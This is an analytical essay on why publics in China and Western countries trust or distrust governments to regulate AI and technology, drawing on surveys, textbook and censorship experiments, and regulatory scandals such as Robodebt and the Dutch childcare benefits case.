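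If Chinese optimism about AI were mainly faith in markets, we would expect Chinese respondents to leave more of the rules to companies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment that provides a test. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries.

Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Because the proposals' features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

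Safety mattered most, with people across all seven countries choosing about 56% of the proposals that put safety first and 44% of those that put innovation first. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so these figures imply that people picked safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

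| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Governments | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
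| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No significant preference | International |

The Chinese results support one half of the market-focused view and contradict the other. Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but not by enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.072). If they had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 7% of samples, and researchers usually require less than 5%. This does not show that people in China are indifferent to safety, and the preference is significant without survey weights. But it is clearly weaker than in Britain, Germany or the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about technology-driven growth, as holders of the market-focused view would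 expect.

Chinese respondents preferred having governments rather than firms make the rules more strongly than people in any other country, for all three uses of AI. They apparently want growth, but with the state in charge. Americans also preferred governments, although the United States relies heavily on self-regulation. The least popular combination across the seven countries was national rules that firms write to promote innovation, which is roughly how Lundgren and Tallberg describe the American approach.

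Chinese respondents also rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, probably out of a habit of agreeing with survey questions. That habit doesn't affect their choices between proposals, but self-censorship still could, because a cautious person may think that the government is the safer answer.

The make-up of the Chinese panel may partly explain why Chinese respondents cared less about safety and more about government control than Western respondents did. Across the whole sample, people with high incomes, high education and professional jobs differed from people with none of these in the same way, by between eight and nine percentage points in each case. About 35% of the Chinese respondents had high incomes by national standards, compared with 13% of the Americans, and the survey weights did not correct for income. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 48%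 of the Indian respondents had high incomes and Indians showed no significant preference for governments.

In the main analysis, which compared people within the same country, neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues had expected both to predict it. In an alternative analysis that divided people into supporters and everyone else, those who trusted firms were slightly more likely to support regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, were also more supportive.

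The more people trusted their government, the more strongly they preferred that it, rather than firms, write the rules. Even people who trusted technology companies had a slight preference for governments. High political trust could help explain why Chinese respondents want the state in charge, but the experiment cannot show where that trust came from.

Supporters of the market-focused view can fairly object that the experiment did not include the policies they favor. Its alternative to government was rules written by technology firms, and supporters of this view distrust established firms that write the rules for their own rivals. No proposal relied on competition or lawsuits, and none included an estimate of how much greater safety would raise prices or delay products. The results also show only which policies people prefer, and those policies could still leave them worse off.

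### Young people who trusted the industry and wanted more rules

An older poll also found both enthusiasm for technology and demand for rules. *From Rhetoric to Regulation* (2022), by the public affairs firm Finsbury Glover Hering, surveyed 2,400 people aged 16 to 26 in China, the United States, Britain and Germany. In China, 90% trusted the technology sector, compared with between 65% and 72% in the three Western countries. Yet 72% of the Chinese respondents wanted more regulation of technology companies, compared with between 25% and 47% in the Western countries.

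Young people in China were also the most likely to worry about how companies used their data, at 83%, compared with 64% in the United States. But 32% felt they personally benefited a great deal from data collection, more than twice the share in any of the Western countries. The market-focused view can explain why people who benefit more are more enthusiastic, but it cannot easily explain why the most enthusiastic group also wanted the most regulation.

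The size of that demand depends on how the question is asked. Wilmerding (2022), a partner at the firm in Hong Kong, wrote that roughly half of the young people it spoke to saw government regulation as the way to control such problems. Her article appeared in January 2022, more than a year into the platform campaign. Investors had taken heavy losses by then, but the poll gives no sign that young people in China thought the state had gone too far.

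## The view that trust is taught: political culture, schooling and censorship

Nearly all the young Chinese in that poll reached high school age after the government rewrote its politics textbooks. The new books taught that markets need the state to correct them, and those lessons may partly explain the wish for more regulation. Some scholars argue that trust in the Chinese government comes mainly from teaching in a broad sense, which includes the values families pass on to children (cultural explanations) and what schools and the media tell people or leave out (informational explanations).

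### Deference and the guardian state

In *The Cultural Logic of Politics in Mainland China and Taiwan* (2015), the political scientist Tianjian Shi made the best-known cultural argument, that people absorb norms early in life and later judge the government by them. One norm concerns whether people see their relationship with rulers as a bargain, in which each side owes the other something, or as a hierarchy like that between parent and child. Another concerns whether they put their own interests or the group's first. A shopkeeper who accepts hierarchy and puts the group first may assume officials had good reasons for a new rule that costs her money, while one who sees a bargain is more likely to think they broke it.

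Shi and Jie Lu described a related ideal of the state as guardian in *The Shadow of Confucianism* (2010). In the old doctrine of *minben*, roughly "the people as the root", rulers are good if they look after the people's welfare, whether or not the people chose them. Someone raised on this ideal would expect the state to protect them from a new technology, even if the state had not yet done anything about it.

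A cruder cultural claim about surveillance is that people in China care less about privacy than Westerners do. *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020), a report from the German research institute MERICS, notes that commentators often assume this.

The informational explanation attributes trust to what people are shown rather than to distinctive values. On this view, Americans who heard only about their regulators' successes for twenty years would trust them too. If this is right, trust should change when textbooks or the news change, whereas a new textbook should make little difference if trust rests on deep cultural norms.

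### A test in ten post-communist countries

Institutional theories contradict both explanations, because they attribute people's trust in institutions to how well those institutions work. The claims that the Chinese government earned public trust through consumer protection or economic growth are both institutional theories.

William Mishler and Richard Rose tested cultural against institutional theories in *What Are the Origins of Political Trust?* (2001). They combined surveys from ten post-communist countries in Europe and the former Soviet Union with data on each country's economic and political performance. They tested a national and an individual version of each theory:

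- If national culture produces trust, people within a country should have similar levels of trust, and countries should differ.
- If upbringing produces it, trust should vary with people's backgrounds and with how far they trust other people.
- If national performance produces it, trust should be higher in countries with stronger economies and cleaner governments.
- If people's own judgements produce it, trust should be higher among those who think their government is doing well, whatever country they live in.

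People's own judgements of performance explained trust best. The cultural theories received little support in either version.

The result is hard to apply to China. Communist rule had collapsed in these countries about a decade earlier, along with its schooling and censorship. The study suggests that communist teaching creates little trust that outlasts the regime, but it cannot show how well such teaching works while it continues. Mishler and Rose also did not measure deference to authority, the norm central to Shi's argument.

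The biggest difficulty is that people's opinions of government performance may also be taught. People who read only good news about food inspectors will rate them highly and trust them, even if the inspectors are incompetent. In a survey, this trust will look like a response to performance. To separate the effect of teaching from the effect of performance, researchers need to change what people learn while the government's actual performance stays the same.

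### New politics textbooks

The Chinese government unintentionally made such a test possible. In 2004 the State Council called the socialisation of young people an "important and urgent strategic task". Between 2004 and 2010, every province except Shanghai introduced new politics textbooks for students entering senior high school. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the differences in timing to measure the books' effect on students' opinions.

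The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, while "market economy" fell from 208 mentions to 67. A new section explained that the government's authority rests on the rule of law. Another passage warned that markets left alone cause waste, instability and wider income gaps.

Beijing and Sichuan show how the comparison works. Beijing introduced the new textbooks in 2007, so students who entered high school there that year used them, while those who entered in 2006 used the old ones. But the two groups also differ in age, which might affect their trust. Sichuan did not switch until 2010, so both age groups there used the old textbooks. Suppose the younger group's trust is higher than the older group's by 0.3 points in Beijing and by 0.1 points in Sichuan. The estimated effect of the new textbooks is then the difference between these gaps, 0.2 points. Cantoni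 and colleagues made this kind of comparison across 29 provinces at once.

A spring 2013 survey covered 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University, 18.6% of those invited. New school textbooks raised students' trust in governments, courts, the army and the police by about a quarter of a standard deviation on an index, enough to move a student from the middle of the ranking to about the 60th percentile. The textbooks also raised the share of students sceptical of free markets by 8.7 percentage points, and led students to see bribery as less common and China as more democratic.

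Two further results suggest the content of the lessons mattered. Trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought shares, which suggests they were not just repeating what they had learned for an exam. But the books did not make students care more about the environment, which the government had also wanted.

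The main weakness is that whole provinces changed textbooks at once. Students from one province share many other influences, so the 1,954 students provide less evidence than 1,954 independent observations would. When Cantoni and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for the effect on trust rose from 0.006 to 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Peking University students are also an unusual sample. They had mastered their textbooks better than most students, which might exaggerate the effect, but they also have a reputation for liberal views, which might reduce it.

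The effect of the new textbooks, a quarter of a standard deviation, is small compared with the differences between countries. If opinions follow a bell curve, Chinese and American respondents in the 2026 Ipsos survey differ by about 1.3 standard deviations on the benefits of AI, more than five times the textbook effect. The comparison is rough because the questions measure different attitudes. Cantoni and colleagues also compared one set of state textbooks with another, so their estimate leaves out the effect of everything the old and new books had in common, and the total effect of political education could be much larger.

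The lessons about markets may be more relevant to AI than the lessons about government. Someone who learned at school that markets need correction would probably prefer AI rules written by governments to rules written by firms, as Chinese respondents did in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

### Free access to uncensored news

Censorship, like textbooks, affects what people know. China's "Great Firewall" blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and The New York Times. People can get round it with inexpensive software, but few do. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested the effect of giving students in Beijing this software for free.

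They recruited about 1,800 students, most of them at one elite university, and set aside the 331 who already used such software. They gave 963 of the others free access for 18 months from December 2015, while 513 stayed behind the firewall. Of those with free access, 650 also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. These students first received newsletters about blocked news sites, then four quizzes. Each quiz paid $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times.

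Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of these students never activated the software, and fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre on China. Students who were also encouraged read The New York Times for an average of 5.6 minutes a week while the quizzes ran, and many kept reading after the payments stopped.

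By the end, trust in the central government was 21.3% lower among the encouraged students than among those who had not been exposed to foreign news. On a scale from 0 to 10, it was 1.58 points below the unexposed students' level of about 7.4. The encouraged students also rated the government's performance lower, by 1.25 points on the economy and 1.31 on politics.

These averages include students who ignored the encouragement. Only about 47% became regular readers of foreign news. If these readers account for the whole effect, their trust fell by about 3.4 points (1.58 ÷ 0.47), which would take it to around 4 out of 10.

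The fall in the performance ratings is directly relevant to Mishler and Rose's result. All the students lived under the same government at the same time, so its actual performance cannot explain why their ratings differed. Their reading changed how well they thought the government was doing. Trust that appears to be based on performance can therefore depend heavily on the information people have.

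Chen and Yang conclude that censorship works partly by reducing demand for uncensored news. Students who had never read a foreign newspaper underestimated how much they could learn from one, so they did not seek one out. Fear seems a less likely reason, because the same students used software that bypasses censorship to visit other blocked sites, and a list experiment gave little sign that they were hiding distrust of the central government.

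The experiment's main weakness is that the encouragement steered elite students to a single newspaper, which the researchers chose partly for its politically sensitive reporting on China. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one critical source. Reading it did not always make students more accurate. The encouraged students predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at 3,046, while the others predicted about 3,364, which was much closer to the actual figure of 3,307.

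Other foreign news might even raise trust. Chen and Yang cite an experiment by Huang and Yeh (2017) in which reading selected foreign articles about other countries could make Chinese readers more favourable towards China. Learning how little American law restrains AI companies might improve a Chinese reader's opinion of Chinese regulators, though learning what the Chinese rules say about "rumours" might worsen it.

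### What people know about social credit

An experiment on China's social credit system is more relevant to the regulation of technology. The system is a collection of mostly local schemes that record whether people and firms keep their obligations. The schemes may reward those who do and restrict others' access to loans, trains or government jobs. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System* reports that at least ten local governments also included penalties for petitioners and protesters.

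For *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao surveyed 750 students at three universities in different regions in 2019 and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read about the social credit system's use in keeping order, such as punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use in repression, such as punishing a citizen who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and a control group read about neither.

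Reading about repression lowered students' support by 12%, or about 0.9 points from an average of 7.5 out of 10. The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media, which fits the idea that the news surprised them most. Reading about public order did not raise support, perhaps because students had already heard that message many times.

Chinese state media gave readers little reason to expect that social credit might be used for political repression. Researchers read 646 reports on the system from three major state outlets and classed only 2.8% as negative. Those negative reports contained a single sentence about possible political repression. In a separate online survey of 2,028 people, support was higher among those who had learned about the system from state media. But people who already support the government may prefer its news, so the survey cannot show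 whether state media increased their support.

The main weakness is that students answered questions soon after reading one short passage. Their support might have recovered within weeks, especially if state media gave them another explanation. They were also judging a single scheme, and people can dislike a scheme without losing trust in the authorities behind it. Still, most of the support remained, so ignorance of repression explains only part of it, at least among these students.

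Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, found a similar effect outside universities. In spring 2023 they ran two online experiments, each with more than 1,000 people, most of them under 40. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance. Some also read that the state used it to monitor the whole population, to target dissidents, or both. Reading about both uses reduced acceptance of every kind of surveillance studied, particularly the more intrusive kinds.

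Their results also count against the claim that people in China do not care about privacy. Respondents largely accepted cameras in streets and housing estates, but support was much lower for tracking people's phones and monitoring how they used them. Deference alone would not explain this difference. Respondents seem to have weighed what they gained against what the state might do with their data, and new information changed their assessment.

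None of these experiments asked about the rules on AI. Researchers could easily adapt the method by telling some respondents about labels and protection for children, telling others about censorship, and then asking everyone how much they trust the regulator. If people already know about the censorship, being told about it should have little effect on their trust.

### Neighbours with a shared heritage

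A Confucian heritage is not enough to produce trust in government, because trust varies widely among the societies that share it, which include mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The Asian Barometer, a long-running series of surveys coordinated from Taipei, has repeatedly found high trust in government in mainland China and Singapore but much lower trust in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. The available survey answers about AI follow the same pattern, with people in Singapore trusting the regulator far more than people in South Korea or Japan do.

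Taiwan is the hardest case for the cultural explanation. People there are much less trusting than people on the mainland, although a theory based on heritage alone would predict at least as much trust. Most of Taiwan's people have Chinese ancestry, and under decades of authoritarian rule its schools taught Confucian texts and loyalty to the state, while on the mainland the Party attacked Confucius during the Cultural Revolution.

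Trust in Hong Kong's government changed quickly while the city's heritage stayed the same. Majorities trusted the government in some polls in the late 2000s, but only a minority did during the protests of 2019. Political conflict, unlike inherited values, can explain a fall of that size within about a decade.

Shi's answer to this kind of objection was that his theory concerned the norms people hold now, which can change when institutions change. Taiwanese people who grew up with competitive elections may have come to see government as a bargain, even though their grandparents saw it as a hierarchy. This makes the theory more plausible but less distinct from the alternatives, because if institutions can weaken deference in Taiwan, schools and state media may be keeping it strong on the mainland.

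South Koreans' low trust in their government fits the informational explanation better than the idea that prosperity is enough. The country's economy grew very quickly within two generations, so a simple growth theory would predict high trust. But South Koreans also have a free press and competitive elections, so they hear about their government's failures every day, often from politicians who want to replace it.

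Singapore fits several explanations. One party has governed it since 1959 and the press is tightly constrained, but the government also has a reputation for competence and honesty. People there may trust the state because they hear little criticism of it, because it serves them well, or both. The high trust in India and Indonesia counts against explanations based on one-party rule, and also against those based on Confucian heritage, since neither country has a Confucian majority.

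### How schooling and experience can reinforce each other

Teaching and experience may partly work together to shape trust, because people need ideas to interpret what happens to them. A family that buys fake medicine could blame the seller, the local inspectors or the whole political system. Learning from a textbook that markets cause chaos without the state makes it easier to blame the seller. If the police then arrest him, the arrest seems to confirm the lesson.

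Experience can also affect whether people believe what they are taught. Most people cannot inspect a dairy or read an app's code, so they learn about most enforcement from the news. They are more likely to believe a report about a successful crackdown if they once got a refund through a consumer association. A respondent whose trust grew this way could not say how much of the increase came from the refund and how much from the report.

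Even a harsh experience can leave people favourable to the central government. Between 1968 and 1978, a Maoist campaign sent 16 to 17 million urban teenagers to work in villages, away from their families and in difficult conditions. *State Mobilization and Political Attitudes* (Lee, Qi and Sun, 2021) compared people who had gone with others, using a sharp cut-off in who was affected. Those who had gone were more critical of local government but less critical of the national government, and more supportive of the regime in general.

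This is the central–local trust gap, and neither simple theory predicts it. If people had judged the government only by how it had treated them, they would have blamed the leadership that ordered the campaign. If they had only absorbed official teaching, those who stayed at home would have been just as favourable. One possible explanation is that the teenagers saw the failings of village officials at first hand but knew the national leaders mainly through propaganda. Lee and colleagues themselves argue that the campaign changed people's identities as well as whom they trusted.

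Experience can still outweigh teaching when people have a lot to lose. The parents who kept buying foreign formula after the melamine scandal could doubt the regulator without reading foreign newspapers, because they knew what bad milk had done to other people's children. The harms of AI are often harder to see, so people's opinion of its regulator is likely to depend more on what they have read and been taught.

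## How Western publics came to want regulation and doubt regulators

People in Western countries also learn about most regulation from the news, but news outlets there report officials' failures as readily as their successes. Western governments gained broad powers over food, medicines and cars after scandals much like China's. Some of them, especially the US government, later lost much of the public's trust, mostly for reasons that had little to do with consumer protection.

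### Food, thalidomide and cars

In 1902 Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, began feeding common food preservatives such as borax to healthy young volunteers to see whether they fell ill. Many did. Newspapers called the volunteers the Poison Squad. Then Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of Chicago's slaughterhouses, and in June 1906 Congress passed a meat inspection law and the Pure Food and Drug Act. The Act banned interstate trade in adulterated or mislabelled food and medicine, and made medicine sellers declare ingredients such as opium and alcohol.

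Companies could still sell a medicine without testing it. In 1937 one firm dissolved a new drug in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. Inspectors could legally seize the product only because the firm had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A year later Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

Thalidomide led to a much stronger drug law in the United States. A West German company launched it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence until the danger became known. In July 1962 Americans learned what she had done, and by October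 Congress had passed a law that required companies to prove that drugs worked and the FDA to approve each one. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object in time.

Kelsey prevented a harm, whereas the Chinese authorities in the Fuyang and melamine scandals punished people after the harm had happened. Photographs of European children showed Americans what she had spared them. But people who hold the market-focused view draw a different lesson from the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more from this than they had gained by avoiding useless drugs.

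Car safety followed a similar course. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in crashes but chose not to. General Motors hired private detectives to look for damaging information about him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. In September 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three-quarters, although they had already been falling for decades, and roads and emergency care also improved.

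These episodes clearly gave agencies more power. They may also have made people trust the government, but that is an assumption, because the standard American survey question on trust dates only from 1958.

### The fall in American trust since 1964

Bell's *Public Trust in Government* (2025) combines surveys by Pew and others that asked how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" was 73% in 1958 and 77% in 1964, then fell to 53% by 1972 and 36% by 1974. It partly recovered in the 1980s, fell to around 20% in the mid-1990s and rose again as the economy grew. It reached 60% in one poll just after the attacks of September 2001. By September 2025 it was 17%, close to the lowest recorded.

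Newer polls show no clear recovery. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* found that the share stayed between 17% and 20% in surveys from May 2025 to March 2026. Napolitan News Service (2026) found 24% in May 2026, but it asked only registered voters and worded the question slightly differently.

The steepest fall in trust came while the state was expanding consumer protection. The Environmental Protection Agency opened in 1970, and Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972. Bell associates the decline with the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and economic trouble. That explanation rests on timing and doesn't establish cause, but it is consistent with the similar declines in both parties. Between 1964 and 1974, trust fell from 80% to 36% among Democrats and from 73% to 38% among Republicans. If consumer protection did build trust in those years, the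 effect was too small to offset the decline.

Consumer advocates may have contributed to the decline. In 1969 students working with Nader published a report accusing the Federal Trade Commission of incompetence and neglecting its duty to the public. The historian Paul Sabin argues in *Public Citizens* (2021) that advocates like Nader weakened faith in government agencies while campaigning for stronger rules. Free-market economists were making a related case. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want. Americans could therefore hear from both left and right that companies needed oversight and that regulators were unreliable.

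Americans' trust in Washington varies with what it is doing. Even the lower of the two American figures on trust to regulate AI, 31%, is well above the 17% who trust Washington in general.

Political trust held up better elsewhere. In Sweden, trust in politicians fell from the late 1960s to the late 1990s, then recovered much of that loss. In a 2023 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 62% of Swiss respondents had high or moderately high trust in their national government, compared with an average of 39%. Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues combined thousands of surveys and found in 2025 that trust in parliaments had fallen by about nine points across democracies since 1990, while trust in the police had risen by about 13. Western publics have become more doubtful of politicians, but not of every public body. Regulators resemble the police in that their officials enforce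 rules, but they are also tied to politicians, who write many of those rules and appoint the people in charge.

### What Germans learned about state records

Germans have had particular reason to fear what a state can do with personal data. The Nazi government used population records to identify Jews for persecution. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers when the Berlin Wall fell.

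In 1983 West Germany planned a census whose answers officials could also use to correct local population registers. Citizens' groups called for a boycott, and the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to begin. In December the court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", the right in principle to decide who discloses and uses one's personal data. It reasoned that computers can combine harmless facts into a revealing profile. It also warned that people who do not know what officials have recorded about them may stay away from protests or political groups. The state could still count its population, but it could not pass the answers to other offices for other purposes. The government held a revised census in 1987.

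The ruling restrained the state itself, whereas most of China's recent data protections restrain companies.

The Stasi's effect on trust is one of the few in this history that researchers have measured. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring East German counties on either side of district borders, where the Stasi had recruited informers at different rates. Years after reunification, people in counties that had more informers still trusted strangers and institutions less.

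Even so, Poushter and colleagues found that most Germans trust their country to regulate AI. One possible reason is that Germans have seen a court stop the government from misusing data, but no survey has tested this.

### Snowden and Cambridge Analytica

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and obtaining users' data from large technology companies. The series that Bell compiled shows little sign that this damaged Americans' trust in their government. Trust was 20% a few days before the first disclosures, 17% in November after a government shutdown, and 24% the following February. Opinion abroad changed much more. In Pew's surveys, the share of Germans who thought the US government respected its people's personal freedoms fell from 81% in 2013 to 58% in 2014.

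The Cambridge Analytica scandal reduced trust in a company, Facebook. In 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people had installed the app, and Facebook had let it collect data on their friends as well, up to 87 million people in all. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that the share of users who believed Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy fell from 79% in 2017 to under 30% after the news. The scandal may also have increased demand for regulation, but it cannot explain the EU's main data protection law, which was adopted two years earlier.

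### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays many parents an allowance towards childcare fees. For years, the tax authority made parents repay the whole allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their own full share of the fees. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 owed €12,000. Officials also labelled many parents fraudsters, often on thin evidence, and refused them affordable repayment plans.

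From 2013, a self-learning model helped choose whom officials investigated by giving each application a risk score. Amnesty International found that a foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them what had raised the scores.

The demands harmed tens of thousands of families, and people with immigrant backgrounds were heavily over-represented among them. Some people lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. The authorities took more than a thousand children from affected families into care, though it is hard to tell how often the debts were the reason.

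In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, the tax authority and parliament, which had demanded a hard line on fraud. It also blamed the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the most seats in the election two months later.

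Dutch trust in politics fell sharply after 2020, but from an unusual peak early in the pandemic. Lockdowns, very long coalition talks and rising prices could all have contributed to the fall. In Pew's 2025 survey, the Dutch were still among the publics most likely to trust their country to regulate AI.

### Robodebt and the Post Office Horizon case

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a yearly total. From 2015 to 2019, the Robodebt scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

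Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefit for 13 fortnights with no income. Averaging the year's A$26,000 gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150, the person appears to have been overpaid by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights. They would receive a demand for A$5,525 despite owing nothing. People who received such demands had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

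The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, many of them poor or ill. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan required a change in the law, and that officials had gone ahead without one. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

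The effect on national trust is hard to detect. In the Australian Election Study, a survey held after each federal election, 25% of respondents said in 2019 that people in government could be trusted, and 30% said so in 2022. The scheme's victims were less than 2% of the population, so even a collapse in their trust would barely change the national average.

From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system from the technology firm Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran the branches. A television drama about the case in January 2024 caused a public outcry, and Parliament quashed most of the convictions that May. The low trust that polls record in Britain predates this outcry. In autumn 2023, what was then a record 45% of people told the British Social Attitudes survey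 that they almost never trusted governments to put the country before their party. The figure was about the same a year later.

These cases gave people concrete reasons to doubt how the state uses software, but surveys do not show that any of them caused a large fall in national trust.

### Why distrust can increase demand for rules

People who expect officials to fail may still want to give them more power. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) argues that people who think businesses will harm them may prefer even corrupt regulation to none.

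Their model is a small imaginary society. People are either civic, meaning that they consider strangers' interests, or uncivic. Each can start a business that produces something worth between 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average. An uncivic owner's business also does harm, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods. The average harm, *e*, is more than 0.5, so it outweighs the average benefit. If α is the share of civic people and there are no rules, the society gains

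0.5 − (1 − α)*e*.

People can vote to have officials control who may start a business. Officials cannot tell who is civic. Civic officials therefore refuse everyone, and uncivic officials let in anyone who pays a bribe. The most profitable bribe is 0.5, which only uncivic owners with the more productive businesses will pay. A harmful business then opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official, so the society gains

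0.5(1 − α)²(0.75 − *e*).

The table shows both results if *e* is 0.8.

| Share of civic people | Gain without rules | Gain with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 20% | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| 0% | −0.30 | −0.03 |

In this example, regulation is better once fewer than about 36% of people are civic. In the bottom row, every official is corrupt, yet regulation still prevents most of the loss because bribes keep out half the harmful businesses. People there would want stricter control, since a complete ban would eliminate the loss.

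The model has two stable outcomes because parents choose how to raise their children based on the society they expect. Parents who expect a civic society expect few rules and few bribes, so their children gain nothing from being uncivic. If being civic is even slightly satisfying, everyone becomes civic and nobody needs the rules. Parents who expect an uncivic society expect regulation and bribery, and their children will do better if they know how to pay and collect bribes. Everyone then becomes uncivic, and voters keep the rules. In both cases the parents' expectations come true, so they have no reason to raise their children differently.

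The data fit the main prediction. Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries, measuring distrust by the share of World Values Survey respondents who said one "can't be too careful" with others. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business, and a similar share of the variation in how freely firms could set prices. The link generally held after the researchers allowed for income, education and population.

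Their evidence on individuals bears more directly on demand for regulation. Within countries, people who distrusted companies or other people were more likely to think competition harmful. In post-communist countries, distrust of other people raised the probability of preferring a planned economy by four percentage points, twice the effect of being unemployed. People who distrusted the government were also more likely to prefer a planned economy, although it would give the government more power.

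The evidence that regulation also reduces trust is weaker. Aghion and colleagues tested this using the end of communism, which suddenly removed controls in societies where trust was already low. As the model predicts, people there reported more corruption, trusted one another less and wanted more state ownership. But these countries also went through economic collapse and political upheaval. The researchers adjusted for growth, unemployment and inequality when analysing the demand for state control, but no adjustment can fully separate the effects of deregulation from those of everything else that happened in those years.

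The model also has limits as a guide to AI. The link between distrust and regulation does not hold when only poor countries are compared. Many of the rules in the data, such as permits for opening a shop, have little to do with product safety. China, which is in the sample, fits the model badly, because its state regulates heavily even though most Chinese respondents in the World Values Survey say that people can be trusted. The model better explains why distrustful Westerners want rules than why trusting Chinese respondents do.

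### Americans who want more AI rules from a government they doubt

American opinion on AI now resembles that of the low-trust society in the model. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and the rest were unsure. That means 68% expected the government to get it wrong, though that share is inflated because the question had no option for "about right". Concern about weak rules was highest among people aged 65 and over, of whom 51% expected too little regulation and 16% too much. Adults under 30 were almost evenly divided, at 38% and 35%.

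Public demand for AI regulation was high in the United States in 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Even among people who love AI, 57% wanted more. Navigator is a progressive group, but conservative-leaning pollsters found similar demand. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that nearly two-thirds of voters supported government regulation, and in a Fox News poll 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

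Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February, 67% of Americans also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If these answers and Navigator's describe the same population, at least 33% of Americans (66 + 67 − 100) both want more regulation and doubt the government's ability to regulate effectively.

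Bullock and colleagues' results seem to contradict the model. Among Americans with similar trust in AI and in AI companies, those who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing AI down. But without that adjustment, people who trusted the government less were more supportive (a correlation of −0.28), because distrust of government and distrust of companies usually go together. Someone who distrusts both may want restrictions because they distrust the companies, despite also distrusting the government. Ruth, the bookkeeper who wants somebody to restrain the firms, is one of these people.

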